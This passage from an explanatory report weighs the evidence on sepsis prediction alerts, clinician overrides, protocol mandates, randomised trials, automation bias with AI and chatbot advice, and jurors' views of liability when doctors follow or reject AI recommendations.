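The table counts each patient once, however many times the score crossed the threshold, but a nurse may have to answer several alerts about the same patient. When Tuttle and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours, the share that proved correct fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong, Currey and colleagues similarly found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within twelve hours.

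Managers and nurses can therefore correctly quote very different figures for the same software. The per-patient figure suits a decision made once, such as whether to add someone to a watch list, while the per-alert figure is more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to draw blood now.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for a few hours, as UCLA's screen did. This reduces interruptions, but if the first alert is a false alarm, the patient may get worse while later alerts are muted. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's ranking accuracy fell from 62% to 53%, close to chance.

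### Who counts as having sepsis

All of these figures depend on how the condition is defined. At the best-balanced thresholds, 11% of alerts at Mass General Brigham were correct by the definition used to train the model, 7% by one based on Medicare's, and 6% by one that federal officials use for surveillance. Even a dispute over whether a prediction was correct can therefore depend on which definition the reviewer applies.

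The definition of sepsis behind most of the recent figures also depends on what clinicians did, because a patient counts as infected only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If a protocol requires both after every alert, a flagged patient whose organs are failing for another reason will meet the definition, and the alert will look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts may have inflated the model's accuracy in this way, although sepsis rates at their sites did not change noticeably after the switch.

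The same definition can also flatter a clinician who overrides, because an infection that nobody treats never enters the count.

Many correct alerts might also arrive after an attentive clinician would already have acted. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read case histories drawn from eight real patients. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset of sepsis, as usually defined. The model at Mass General Brigham typically gave 3.4 hours' warning of onset. The survey may overstate the gap, because clinicians reading a case history are probably more alert to sepsis than clinicians with a dozen patients.

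### How often overrides are right

Judging an override takes more work than checking an alert, because a reviewer has to read the chart and decide whether the clinician had a good reason. Researchers have done this mostly for drug alerts, which warn about allergies, interactions, duplicate prescriptions and doses. Pharmacists or doctors draw up criteria for an acceptable override and apply them to a sample of cases.

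Karen Nanji and colleagues carried out two of the best-known audits. The first covered more than 157,000 alerts to 1,718 outpatient clinicians in the Boston area. Clinicians overrode 52% of the alerts, and reviewers judged 53% of the overrides appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*. The second covered three years at a large teaching hospital, where clinicians overrode 73% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate, Becker's Hospital Review reports. Only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate when the alert was about a patient with poor kidney function.

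Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of overridden alerts. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. It ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts and from 27% to 88% for kidney alerts. The 0% figure came from a sample of only 15 overrides.

The studies used different criteria, and reviewers within each study agreed closely with one another, so careless reviewing does not explain the spread. Nanji's outpatient audit judged 12% of drug-interaction overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals over the same three years and reports 68%. Its sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and the software had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Both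 should have lowered its figure. The gap is probably there because one set of reviewers accepted reasons that the other rejected, such as a promise to monitor the patient.

The quality of the alerts matters at least as much. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, clinicians overrode all 37,100 alerts that recommended a different dose because of poor kidney function, according to the trade publication EHRIntelligence. Reviewers judged 90.5% of the overrides appropriate, but only 12.5% of the alerts. A hospital that counted only overrides would have blamed clinicians when the main fault was in the software.

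Clinicians can also override an alert without appearing to. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* counted it as an override when a doctor withdrew a prescription after an alert and re-entered it within 48 hours. Software that recorded only the first response would have listed these cases as compliance. Reviewers judged the alert clinically relevant in 28 of 382 cases sampled from 20 frequently overridden alerts.

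A high share of appropriate overrides is weak evidence of clinicians' skill when most alerts are false. The second version of the Epic model was wrong about 74 to 87 of every 100 patients it flagged. A clinician who dismissed half of its alerts at random would be right in about 74% to 87% of her dismissals, but she would also dismiss about half of the flagged patients who had sepsis. An audit needs to report how many true alerts clinicians dismissed as well as how many dismissals were right.

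The reviewers' judgements seem to match real harm. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed also looked for injuries from medicines, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more injuries. In one intensive care study, inappropriate overrides were six times as likely as appropriate ones to be associated with an actual or potential injury. These audits give managers good reason to act on some overrides, provided they first identify which ones warrant action.

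Drug alerts are an imperfect guide to sepsis alerts because a doctor who overrides an interaction warning usually knows what the two drugs do and what the patient has tolerated before, whereas a sepsis alert concerns a diagnosis that nobody has yet made. The best figures on responses to AI predictions come from the Johns Hopkins sepsis system, which asks clinicians to confirm or dismiss each alert. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Nature Medicine*, report that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. These figures don't show how often clinicians were right to disagree with the software.

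To find that out, reviewers would have to read a sample of the dismissed alerts, using only what the clinician could have known at the time. They would also need to separate disputes over the prediction from disputes over the action. Hospital screens seldom make that distinction.

### New York's sepsis rules

Rory Staunton, a 12-year-old boy from New York City, died of sepsis in 2012 after an emergency department had sent him home. The following year New York became the first state to require hospitals to adopt sepsis protocols, and it also required them to train staff and report cases to the state. Most of these protocols began when a clinician recognised sepsis, so they are better evidence about fixed treatment steps than about obeying software.

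Seymour and colleagues (2017), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, studied 49,331 patients treated under these rules at 149 hospitals. Staff completed the first set of steps (cultures, lactate and antibiotics) within three hours for 82.5% of patients. Each additional hour taken to complete these steps was associated with 4% higher odds of death, and the increase was the same for each hour's delay in giving antibiotics. For a patient with a 20% risk of dying, 4% higher odds would raise the risk to about 20.6%.

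Slower completion of the fluid infusion made no detectable difference. This matters for disputes like Adam Hart's, because the infusion is the step clinicians most often have reason to fear, and the evidence in these records for acting quickly is weakest for that step.

The study included only patients for whom staff started a protocol within six hours and finished its steps within twelve. It therefore can't show what happened to patients whom staff deliberately kept off the protocol, or to people treated for sepsis they didn't have. Patients treated more slowly may also have had vaguer symptoms, which take longer to diagnose and may make a patient harder to save. That would make delay look more harmful than it is. But staff tend to hurry for the patients closest to death, which would make delay look less harmful.

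Kahn and colleagues (2019), in *JAMA*, used a stronger design, comparing New York with four states that had no such rules (Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey) across about a million sepsis admissions from 2011 to September 2015. In New York, the share of sepsis patients who died in hospital fell from 26.3% before the rules to 22.0% afterwards. In the other states, it fell from 22.0% to 19.1%.

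Mortality in states without a mandate therefore fell by about two-thirds as much as in New York. A hospital that compared only its own deaths before and after the rules would have attributed the whole fall to them. After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals and for earlier trends, Kahn and colleagues still found a benefit. Two and a half years after the rules took effect, mortality in New York was 3.2 percentage points lower than expected, with a plausible range of 1.0 to 5.4.

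This is the best evidence from hospital records that a mandate can save lives, but some doubt remains. New York began with higher mortality and so had more room to improve. The researchers also identified sepsis from discharge codes, which hospitals may have used differently once the state began monitoring them. The mandate required each hospital to have a protocol and report on it, but the results don't show whether hospitals that punished clinicians for individual overrides did better than those that let clinicians decide on exceptions.

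### Medicare's bundle

In October 2015, Medicare began measuring every hospital on the sepsis bundle, under the name SEP-1. A patient who receives every step but one counts as a failure. The measure clearly changed care, but its effect on survival was unclear.

Rhee and colleagues (2021), in *JAMA Network Open*, followed 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 hospitals from late 2013 to the end of 2017. The share who had a lactate test rose from 55% to 77%, with a jump when the measure began. The share who died in hospital or left for hospice care was 20.3% before the measure and 20.4% after it. The researchers found no improvement after adjusting for how ill the patients were. They identified patients from clinical data instead of billing codes, so changes in how hospitals labelled sepsis are less likely to have distorted the result.

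Townsend and colleagues (2022), in *CHEST*, studied individual patients and reached a far more favourable result for SEP-1. They matched Medicare patients whose care met the measure with similar patients whose care did not. About 22% of the first group died within 30 days, compared with 27% of the second. If compliance caused that difference, rising compliance should have saved many lives, and Rhee and colleagues should have seen some sign of it.

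Differences between patients may explain much of the gap. Staff can easily complete every step for someone with a high fever, an obvious pneumonia and no other illness. They struggle to do so for someone whose heart is failing or whose infection is hard to find, and that person is more likely to die whatever they do. Matching can correct for recorded illnesses and readings but not for a doctor's unrecorded reasons to hold back, and overrides often depend on such reasons.

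SEP-1 does allow for some disputes over the required treatment. The standard infusion is 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram, or about two litres for a 70-kilogram person. A prescriber may order less if they record the smaller volume and a reason in the chart, such as heart failure, kidney failure or concern about fluid overload. A patient like Hart's, with failing kidneys, would probably qualify. But the prescriber has to write the exception, so a bedside nurse who is right about the danger can't satisfy the measure alone. If a prescriber orders less fluid without recording why, the hospital's score falls just as it would if someone had forgotten the standard infusion.

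Managers who insist on the full volume because "Medicare requires it" are therefore overstating the rule. But the documentation takes time, and a hospital's own screen may have no convenient place to enter it.

Dutta and colleagues note that SEP-1 remains the required standard for reporting. It now affects hospitals' Medicare payments. A proposed national measure would instead be based on hospitals' sepsis deaths. That might weaken the incentive to enforce each step, since a hospital would gain nothing from giving an infusion that didn't help the patient. The measure would also give hospitals an incentive to label more mild cases as sepsis, unless the definition prevented that.

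### Acting on alerts at Johns Hopkins and in San Diego

Adams and colleagues (2022), also in *Nature Medicine*, examined what happens when clinicians act on a machine's prediction, which none of the studies above tested. They used data from the Johns Hopkins system, which monitored about 590,000 patients at five hospitals, and analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7% in relative terms) among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

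Both groups of patients in the comparison had alerts. A doctor who confirms an alert within three hours may have a clearer case, a quieter shift or more nurses to help, and any of these could improve survival even if the alert did nothing. The researchers adjusted for what the record contained, but it mostly omits staffing and the doctor's own impression of the patient.

A second limit, more relevant to mandates, is that every patient in the analysis had sepsis. The study therefore supports confirming correct alerts promptly, which few clinicians would dispute, but it leaves out everyone for whom dismissing the alert was the right decision. A rule requiring clinicians to confirm every alert would also apply to those patients and could expose them to harm from needless treatment.

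The University of California, San Diego, evaluated its own system, COMPOSER, with a before-and-after comparison. Brooks (2024) reports in *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* that the software reads more than 150 items in the record and alerts the emergency nurse, who decides whether to pass the warning to the doctor. Gabriel Wardi, one of the researchers, told colleagues that an alert "doesn't mean you start treatment, but you at least consider it", so the hospital left clinicians free to override it.

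The researchers compared the 705 days before the launch with the 145 days after it, covering more than 6,000 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments. The in-hospital death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative drop of 17%. Completion of the sepsis bundle rose by 5 percentage points, a relative increase of 10%. The plausible range for the fall in the death rate was 0.3 to 3.5 points, so the true benefit could be small.

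Better compliance can't explain the whole fall in deaths. An extra 5 patients in every 100 completed the bundle, and 1.9 fewer in every 100 died. If the extra bundles alone explained the fall, every 100 of them would have had to prevent 38 deaths, in a group where only about 11 in 100 patients were dying. Some patients may have received antibiotics sooner without completing every step, or completed the steps earlier than before. The rest could be due to chance or other changes at the hospital. The "before" period began in January 2021 and included several waves of Covid, while the "after" period was a single winter and spring. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate what mortality would have been without the software, but such a model can only project trends in the data it was given.

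Better detection can also lower the death rate without saving anyone. Suppose a hospital records 1,000 patients with sepsis and 200 die, a rate of 20%. After it introduces an alert, staff also record 300 milder cases, and 9 of those patients die. The rate falls to 209 out of 1,300, or 16%, even though no patient's outcome has changed. Dutta and colleagues raise this objection to the only study they found that linked the Epic model to better survival, a before-and-after comparison that reported 44% lower odds of death. The study used billing codes to identify sepsis, at a time when staff were paying more attention to the condition.

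*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review from the US government agency AHRQ, examined studies of tools for predicting and recognising sepsis in adults. It found no demonstrated effect on mortality, length of stay or the care patients received, and rated the strength of the evidence from wards as low. The tools could still help, particularly in hospitals with a better model or more staff to check its alerts. But managers who discipline a nurse for overriding one of these tools can't yet cite conclusive hospital data showing that following it would have saved lives.

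## What controlled experiments show

In a controlled experiment, researchers assign the alert or protocol at random, so only chance makes one group of patients sicker than the other to begin with. This lets them separate the effect of following an alert from a clinician's reasons for following it, which they can't do with hospital records. But experiments usually test a narrow version of a rule, and many use written cases or mannequins instead of patients.

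### Making an override difficult

The most direct test of compulsion involved a warning against prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Starting in August 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to one of two groups. When clinicians in the first group tried to order both drugs, they got a "nearly hard stop". According to Penn Medicine, this blocked the order unless they certified that the patient needed both, using a deliberately inconvenient method. HCPLive reports that they had to phone the pharmacy. The second group got the hospitals' standard practice, which Penn Medicine describes as a pharmacist's intervention and HCPLive as a pop-up that doctors could easily dismiss.

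Clinicians dropped the order for at least ten minutes after 111 of 194 near-hard stops (57%), compared with 20 of 148 alerts in the other group (14%). But after six months the university's review board ended the trial because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine says that none of the four came to harm. Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the stop "actually hurt people", which is consistent with Penn Medicine's statement only if he counted the delay itself as harm.

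The researchers counted a dropped order as the "desired response" whether or not the patient needed both drugs, so a harmful delay could count as a success. The near-hard stop prevented about 85 more orders than standard practice did, or roughly 21 for each delayed treatment. Whether that benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many bleeds the stop prevented, which a trial with 342 alerts was too small to show. About 300 patients a year at Penn's hospitals still received both drugs, sometimes for good reasons, such as treating people with HIV.

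The review board at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the stop was so obviously better that withholding it from some patients would be unethical. Evidently, a committee can be confident about a mandate and still fail to foresee its side effects.

In a companion trial, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a milder form of compulsion. Some clinicians had to respond to a warning about combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, while others saw a passive commercial alert. Both groups dropped about a quarter of the orders, so requiring a response made no difference. The two trials involved different drugs and are only loosely comparable, but together they suggest that the effort of overriding matters more than having to respond. If so, a sepsis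 alert that a nurse can clear with one click will change practice less than a rule requiring her to get a doctor's approval to override the protocol.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies of drug alerts, almost all of which reported better prescribing. Besides Strom's trial, the review highlights a study of heart surgery in which wound infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive courses of antibiotics. Better compliance with an alert can therefore accompany worse results for some patients.

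### Strict protocols against doctors' usual care

The largest trials of mandatory sepsis protocols tested the treatment steps, and they began after someone had recognised the illness. They built on a 2001 trial by Emanuel Rivers and colleagues in a Detroit emergency department, where staff gave 130 patients six hours of "early goal-directed therapy". Staff placed a catheter in a large vein near the heart, measured the pressure and oxygen there, and gave fluids, blood pressure drugs, transfusions or heart stimulants until the readings reached set targets. Of these patients, 30.5% died in hospital, compared with 46.5% of those who had ordinary care. The international sepsis bundle then included versions of these targets for about a decade.

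Three much larger trials compared the strict protocol with whatever the treating doctors thought best:

| Trial | Hospitals | Patients | Deaths under the strict protocol | Deaths under usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCESS (2014) | 31 in the United States | 1,341 | 21.0% | 18.9% |
| ARISE (2014) | 51, mostly in Australia and New Zealand | 1,600 | 18.6% | 18.8% |
| ProMISe (2015) | 56 in England | 1,260 | 29.5% | 29.2% |

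ProCESS counted deaths in hospital within 60 days, and the other two counted all deaths within 90. ProCESS also had a third group, whose doctors followed a simpler protocol that didn't require the catheter, and 18.2% of those patients died. None of the differences was larger than chance could explain.

ProCESS, ARISE and ProMISe tested the catheter and its targets as additions to usual care, so their results do not show that sepsis protocols are useless. By 2014 usual care already included much of what Rivers's protocol had introduced. ARISE and ProMISe required staff to start antibiotics before a patient could enter the trial, and the average ProCESS patient had already received about two litres of fluid. The usual care patients had therefore had early recognition, antibiotics and fluids, which make up most of today's bundle.

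Usual care and the patients in Detroit were both very different from those in the later trials. The blood returning to the Detroit patients' hearts carried much less oxygen, a sign that they were sicker. Deaths under usual care fell from 46.5% in Detroit to 18.9% in ProCESS, but it isn't possible to say how much of that fall came from better treatment. The three trials also can't show what a protocol would do in a hospital where staff still overlook sepsis for hours.

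The trials show that a mandatory step can be unnecessary. A doctor who declined to place the catheter in 2010 would have violated the bundle, but on average her patients would have done no worse. Extra treatment may also have caused harm. In ProCESS, 6% of patients on the simpler protocol, who received the most fluid, developed kidney failure that required dialysis, compared with about 3% in each of the other groups. The researchers compared many outcomes, so this difference could be due to chance.

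The CLOVERS trial (2023) tested fluid volume directly in 1,563 American patients. Doctors either restricted further fluids and turned to blood pressure drugs sooner, or gave fluids freely. About 14% of patients in the restricted group and 15% in the other died within 90 days, which was again no clear difference. This supports leaving the amount of later fluid to the doctor's judgement. But every patient had already received at least a litre, so the trial doesn't settle disputes like Adam Hart's, which was over the first infusion for a woman whose kidneys had failed.

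### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

The largest of the alert trials discussed here is SCREEN, which covered 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* reports that the software ran on every ward from October 2019, but at first nobody could see its alerts. Every two months, the researchers made the alerts visible on five more wards, in random order. The software used a fixed rule based on fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion, not a learned model. Each alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team. The bedside nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge it, but they did not have to treat the patient.

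In *JAMA*, Arabi and colleagues (2024) reported the results for about 60,000 patients. After statistical adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower when staff could see the alerts, with a plausible range of 7% to 23%. Staff were 30% more likely to test lactate within twelve hours of an alert and about twice as likely to order fluids. However, emergency calls for patients whose hearts or breathing had stopped, new dialysis, and infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often multiplies after antibiotics, also became more common.

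This is much stronger evidence that alerts can save lives than any before-and-after comparison. Its main weakness is that visible alerts became more common as the trial went on, so the researchers had to separate the alerts' effect from other changes over the twenty months. They adjusted for time, but Covid arrived partway through, and *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* notes that hospitals turned some wards over to Covid patients. The extra dialysis and gut infections may also mean some patients received treatment they didn't need.

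For managers, SCREEN supports an alert that staff must acknowledge, but not a rule that they must then follow fixed steps. It also doesn't show whether compulsory acknowledgement helped, because every visible alert required it.

Smaller trials, which likewise left treatment to clinicians, had mixed results. At Stanford, Downing and colleagues (2019) randomly showed or withheld a severe sepsis alert for 1,123 patients. Doctors ordered new antibiotics within three hours for 35% of the patients with a visible alert and 37% of the others. Shimabukuro and colleagues (2017) tested a machine-learning alert on 142 intensive care patients in San Francisco. Of the patients with the alert, 9% died, compared with 21% of those without it. The groups differed by only ten deaths, and the team included employees of the company that made the software.

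Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested the Epic Sepsis Model in a Cleveland emergency department. For a random half of 598 patients, doctors and a pharmacist could see the warning. The typical patient in that half got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other half. Patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The pharmacist may have mattered as much as the score, because a second trained person was looking at the case and could prepare the drug. A model with many false alarms can still speed up treatment if somebody competent sorts through them.

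An alert can also do harm when doctors are free to ignore it. Wilson and colleagues (2021) tested a pop-up that alerted doctors to failing kidneys and offered suitable orders. It made no overall difference across 6,030 patients in six American hospitals. In the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients died when doctors saw the alert and 8.6% when they didn't. Nobody has a good explanation for this, and the finding rests on fewer than 800 patients. The alert was usually accurate, so accuracy alone didn't make it safe.

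### Whether clinicians catch bad advice

Giving clinicians the right to override protects patients only if clinicians notice when the software is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with sudden respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. The first two cases had no AI prediction. Of the next six, three had predictions from a reasonable model and three had predictions from a deliberately biased one.

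| What the clinician saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The explanations were heatmaps showing which part of the X-ray had driven the prediction. For this model, they highlighted low bone density, which is unrelated to pneumonia. Clinicians who saw the heatmaps did only 2.3 points better than those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

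Bad advice lowered accuracy almost four times as much as good advice raised it. On these figures, software that gave no explanations would do more harm than good if more than about one in five of its predictions came from a biased model. That threshold depends on how severe the bias is, and no hospital would knowingly buy the biased models in the experiment. But a model that works well for most patients may behave like a biased one for a particular group, such as the leukaemia patients in Melissa Beebe's unit.

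Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

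Doctors were much better at stopping dangerous sepsis treatment in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward in London with a mannequin, working monitors and an experimenter playing a nurse. Each doctor chose doses of fluid and a blood pressure drug for six patients, saw a recommendation supposedly from an AI but written by the researchers, and said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to give it. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The 92% reported in the abstract also counts cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose.

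The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but doctors on a real ward would probably stop fewer, because the unsafe doses in the experiment were extreme and the doctors had no competing patients or time pressure. They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. A third of the experiment's recommendations were unsafe. If only 50 in 1,000 were, doctors who behaved the same way would stop about 42 unsafe recommendations and 276 safe ones, so only 13% of their interventions would be necessary. A manager who looked only at that percentage would think the doctors were obstructive, though they would have stopped most of the dangerous doses. Stopping a safe dose needn't injure anyone, because the doctor still treats the patient.

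In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where the doctors looked. The doctors looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, but didn't return to the chart or monitor more often to find out why. The study also found no clear increase in attention to the AI's explanations, although it had usable data from just 19 doctors and could have missed one. The doctors seem to have recognised a bad dose because it was far from their own, which would work less well for an error that looked plausible.

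In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to persuade the doctor to accept the AI's dose. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in. That is reassuring about pressure from a colleague, but the experiment did not test the usual dispute, in which a nurse objects and someone senior insists on the protocol. Being able to escalate did prove valuable, as doctors asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice and in 57% after seeing an unsafe recommendation.

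### When the best answer lies near the advice

An October 2026 preprint by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, comes closest to comparing strict adherence to AI advice with clinical discretion in sepsis. The researchers first checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations scored better overall than the treatments doctors had chosen, but they had no advantage for patients with abnormal results from many organ systems or with several very different plausible treatments.

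The researchers then gave 228 American critical care doctors four to six difficult cases each. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible treatment in advance. Doctors working without AI chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time. Those shown a single AI recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, though the difference could have been due to chance. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen a top-rated treatment only 31.8% of the time.

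So a mandate would have made decisions much worse in these cases, even though the same system had looked better than doctors across all patients. This is a serious problem for managers who justify a mandate by a model's average performance, because clinicians are most likely to object in unusual cases. The researchers chose difficult cases, so the result doesn't extend to ordinary sepsis, where the AI might have outperformed clinicians. The result also relies on a panel's ratings, which are a substitute for knowing whether the patients would have lived.

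Doctors often improved on poor advice without rejecting it entirely. The treatments formed a grid of fluid amounts and blood pressure drug use. When the recommendation was poor, many doctors chose a treatment one square away, for instance by keeping the suggested fluid and changing the drugs. They were far more likely to reach a top-rated treatment than doctors who moved further. A hospital that records only whether staff placed the recommended order would count this as an override and miss what the AI and the doctor each contributed.

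The single recommendation also worked better than a list of treatments to avoid, which left doctors at 42.9%. This surprised the researchers, who had expected less directive advice to encourage independent thought. Of the seven doctors who wrote that the AI's advice had made them think harder about the case, five had seen the single recommendation. But some doctors did follow the recommendation. Those who received one chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided doctors, and the increase was no smaller when the advice was poor.

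### Advice from language models

Chatbots and similar systems can produce fluent arguments for a diagnosis, which might make their mistakes harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases.

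Doctors given sound AI suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases would be about 28 points if the others were unaffected. Using the suggestions was optional, and around 70% of the doctors in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show that doctors with the faulty suggestions did worse than they would have done alone. It does show that doctors left many errors uncorrected even though they had training and were free to ignore the suggestions. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result concerns the doctors' behaviour and remains relevant even though newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o.

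Better warnings may help. In a 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI saw suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. These warnings worked better than the heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment, perhaps because doctors can see from a red light that something is wrong without having to interpret an image. The traffic light depends on the other models detecting the error, which may be easier with a planted mistake than with one that all four models would make.

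Clinicians can also ignore correct advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well by itself. Managers can fairly cite that result against giving clinicians unlimited discretion. Clinicians may also defer to AI less in real clinics than in experiments with planted errors. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, analysts could not reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. That is evidence against wholesale copying, but it can't show whether doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes.

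Together with the X-ray and mammogram studies, these trials suggest that letting clinicians override a tool does not ensure that they will catch its errors, which undermines hospitals' common assurance that this freedom makes the tool safe. But requiring clinicians to follow the tool would let every error through, including the extreme doses that most of Festor's doctors stopped. A hospital that relies on clinicians as a safeguard should test how often they detect planted errors in its own software, as airports test their baggage screeners.

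### How mock jurors assign blame

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) examined how jurors might judge a doctor's decision to follow or override AI advice. The 2,000 participants, all American adults, each read one of four versions of a story in which an AI system recommended a standard or unusual drug dose, a doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. They then judged whether the doctor had acted reasonably.

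Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting the AI's recommendation of a standard dose than for rejecting it. Doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting an unusual dose and giving standard care instead. The participants were therefore less hostile to following a machine than many doctors fear. In sepsis, the protocol is usually also the standard treatment, so the finding on standard doses is the relevant one, and it favours compliance.

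Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked about 1,300 adults to consider a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was mentioned, and 73% did when an AI system had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. For lung cancer, the figures were 65% and 79%. When the AI had also missed the problem, participants judged the radiologist about the same as when no AI was mentioned. They were more forgiving when they learned how often the software raised false alarms.

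That last finding could matter a great deal in sepsis lawsuits. A jury will think worse of a nurse if it hears only that "the computer warned her" than if it also hears that about 85 of every 100 flagged patients didn't have sepsis. A hospital that measures its alerts' accuracy would produce evidence that could help its staff.

Such studies may not predict verdicts well. Participants read a short story alone and answer within minutes, while real jurors hear opposing experts and a judge's instructions, then argue with one another. Jena and colleagues (2012) found that under 5% of American malpractice lawsuits ended in a trial verdict and that doctors won about 80% of those verdicts, but most participants in Bernstein's study sided with the patient even when no AI was involved. The absolute percentages are therefore a poor guide to anyone's chance of losing in court. The direction of the effect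 is more credible, because the versions of the story differed only in what the AI had found or what participants knew about it. The effect may influence settlements as well as trials.

Both experiments concern doctors who were free to choose, so they do not show how jurors would treat a nurse whose employer had told her to follow the alert, or how jurors would divide the blame between her and the hospital. Researchers could easily add a sentence about hospital policy to the scenario, and the results would bear directly on the fears that Massachusetts nurses reported.

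### A trial of the override rule itself

The trials described here randomised alerts, treatments, advice and the effort needed to get past a warning. Strom's trial of a near-hard stop came closest to testing who makes the final decision, but its alert concerned two drugs, not a prediction about a patient. None of the trials randomly assigned some wards to let nurses override a sepsis alert freely and others to require a doctor's permission to override the same alert.

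Such a trial would be hard to run with death as the outcome. In the earlier example of a ward with 1,000 alerts, discretion delayed treatment for 7.5 patients who needed it. If each delay raised the risk of death by 10 percentage points, discretion would cause 0.75 extra deaths per 1,000 alerts. With a death rate of about 10% among flagged patients, researchers would need roughly 2.5 million alerts under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. SCREEN, one of the largest trials of its kind, had a planned enrollment of only 65,250 patients. This calculation leaves out any lives that discretion saved by sparing patients a dangerous treatment.

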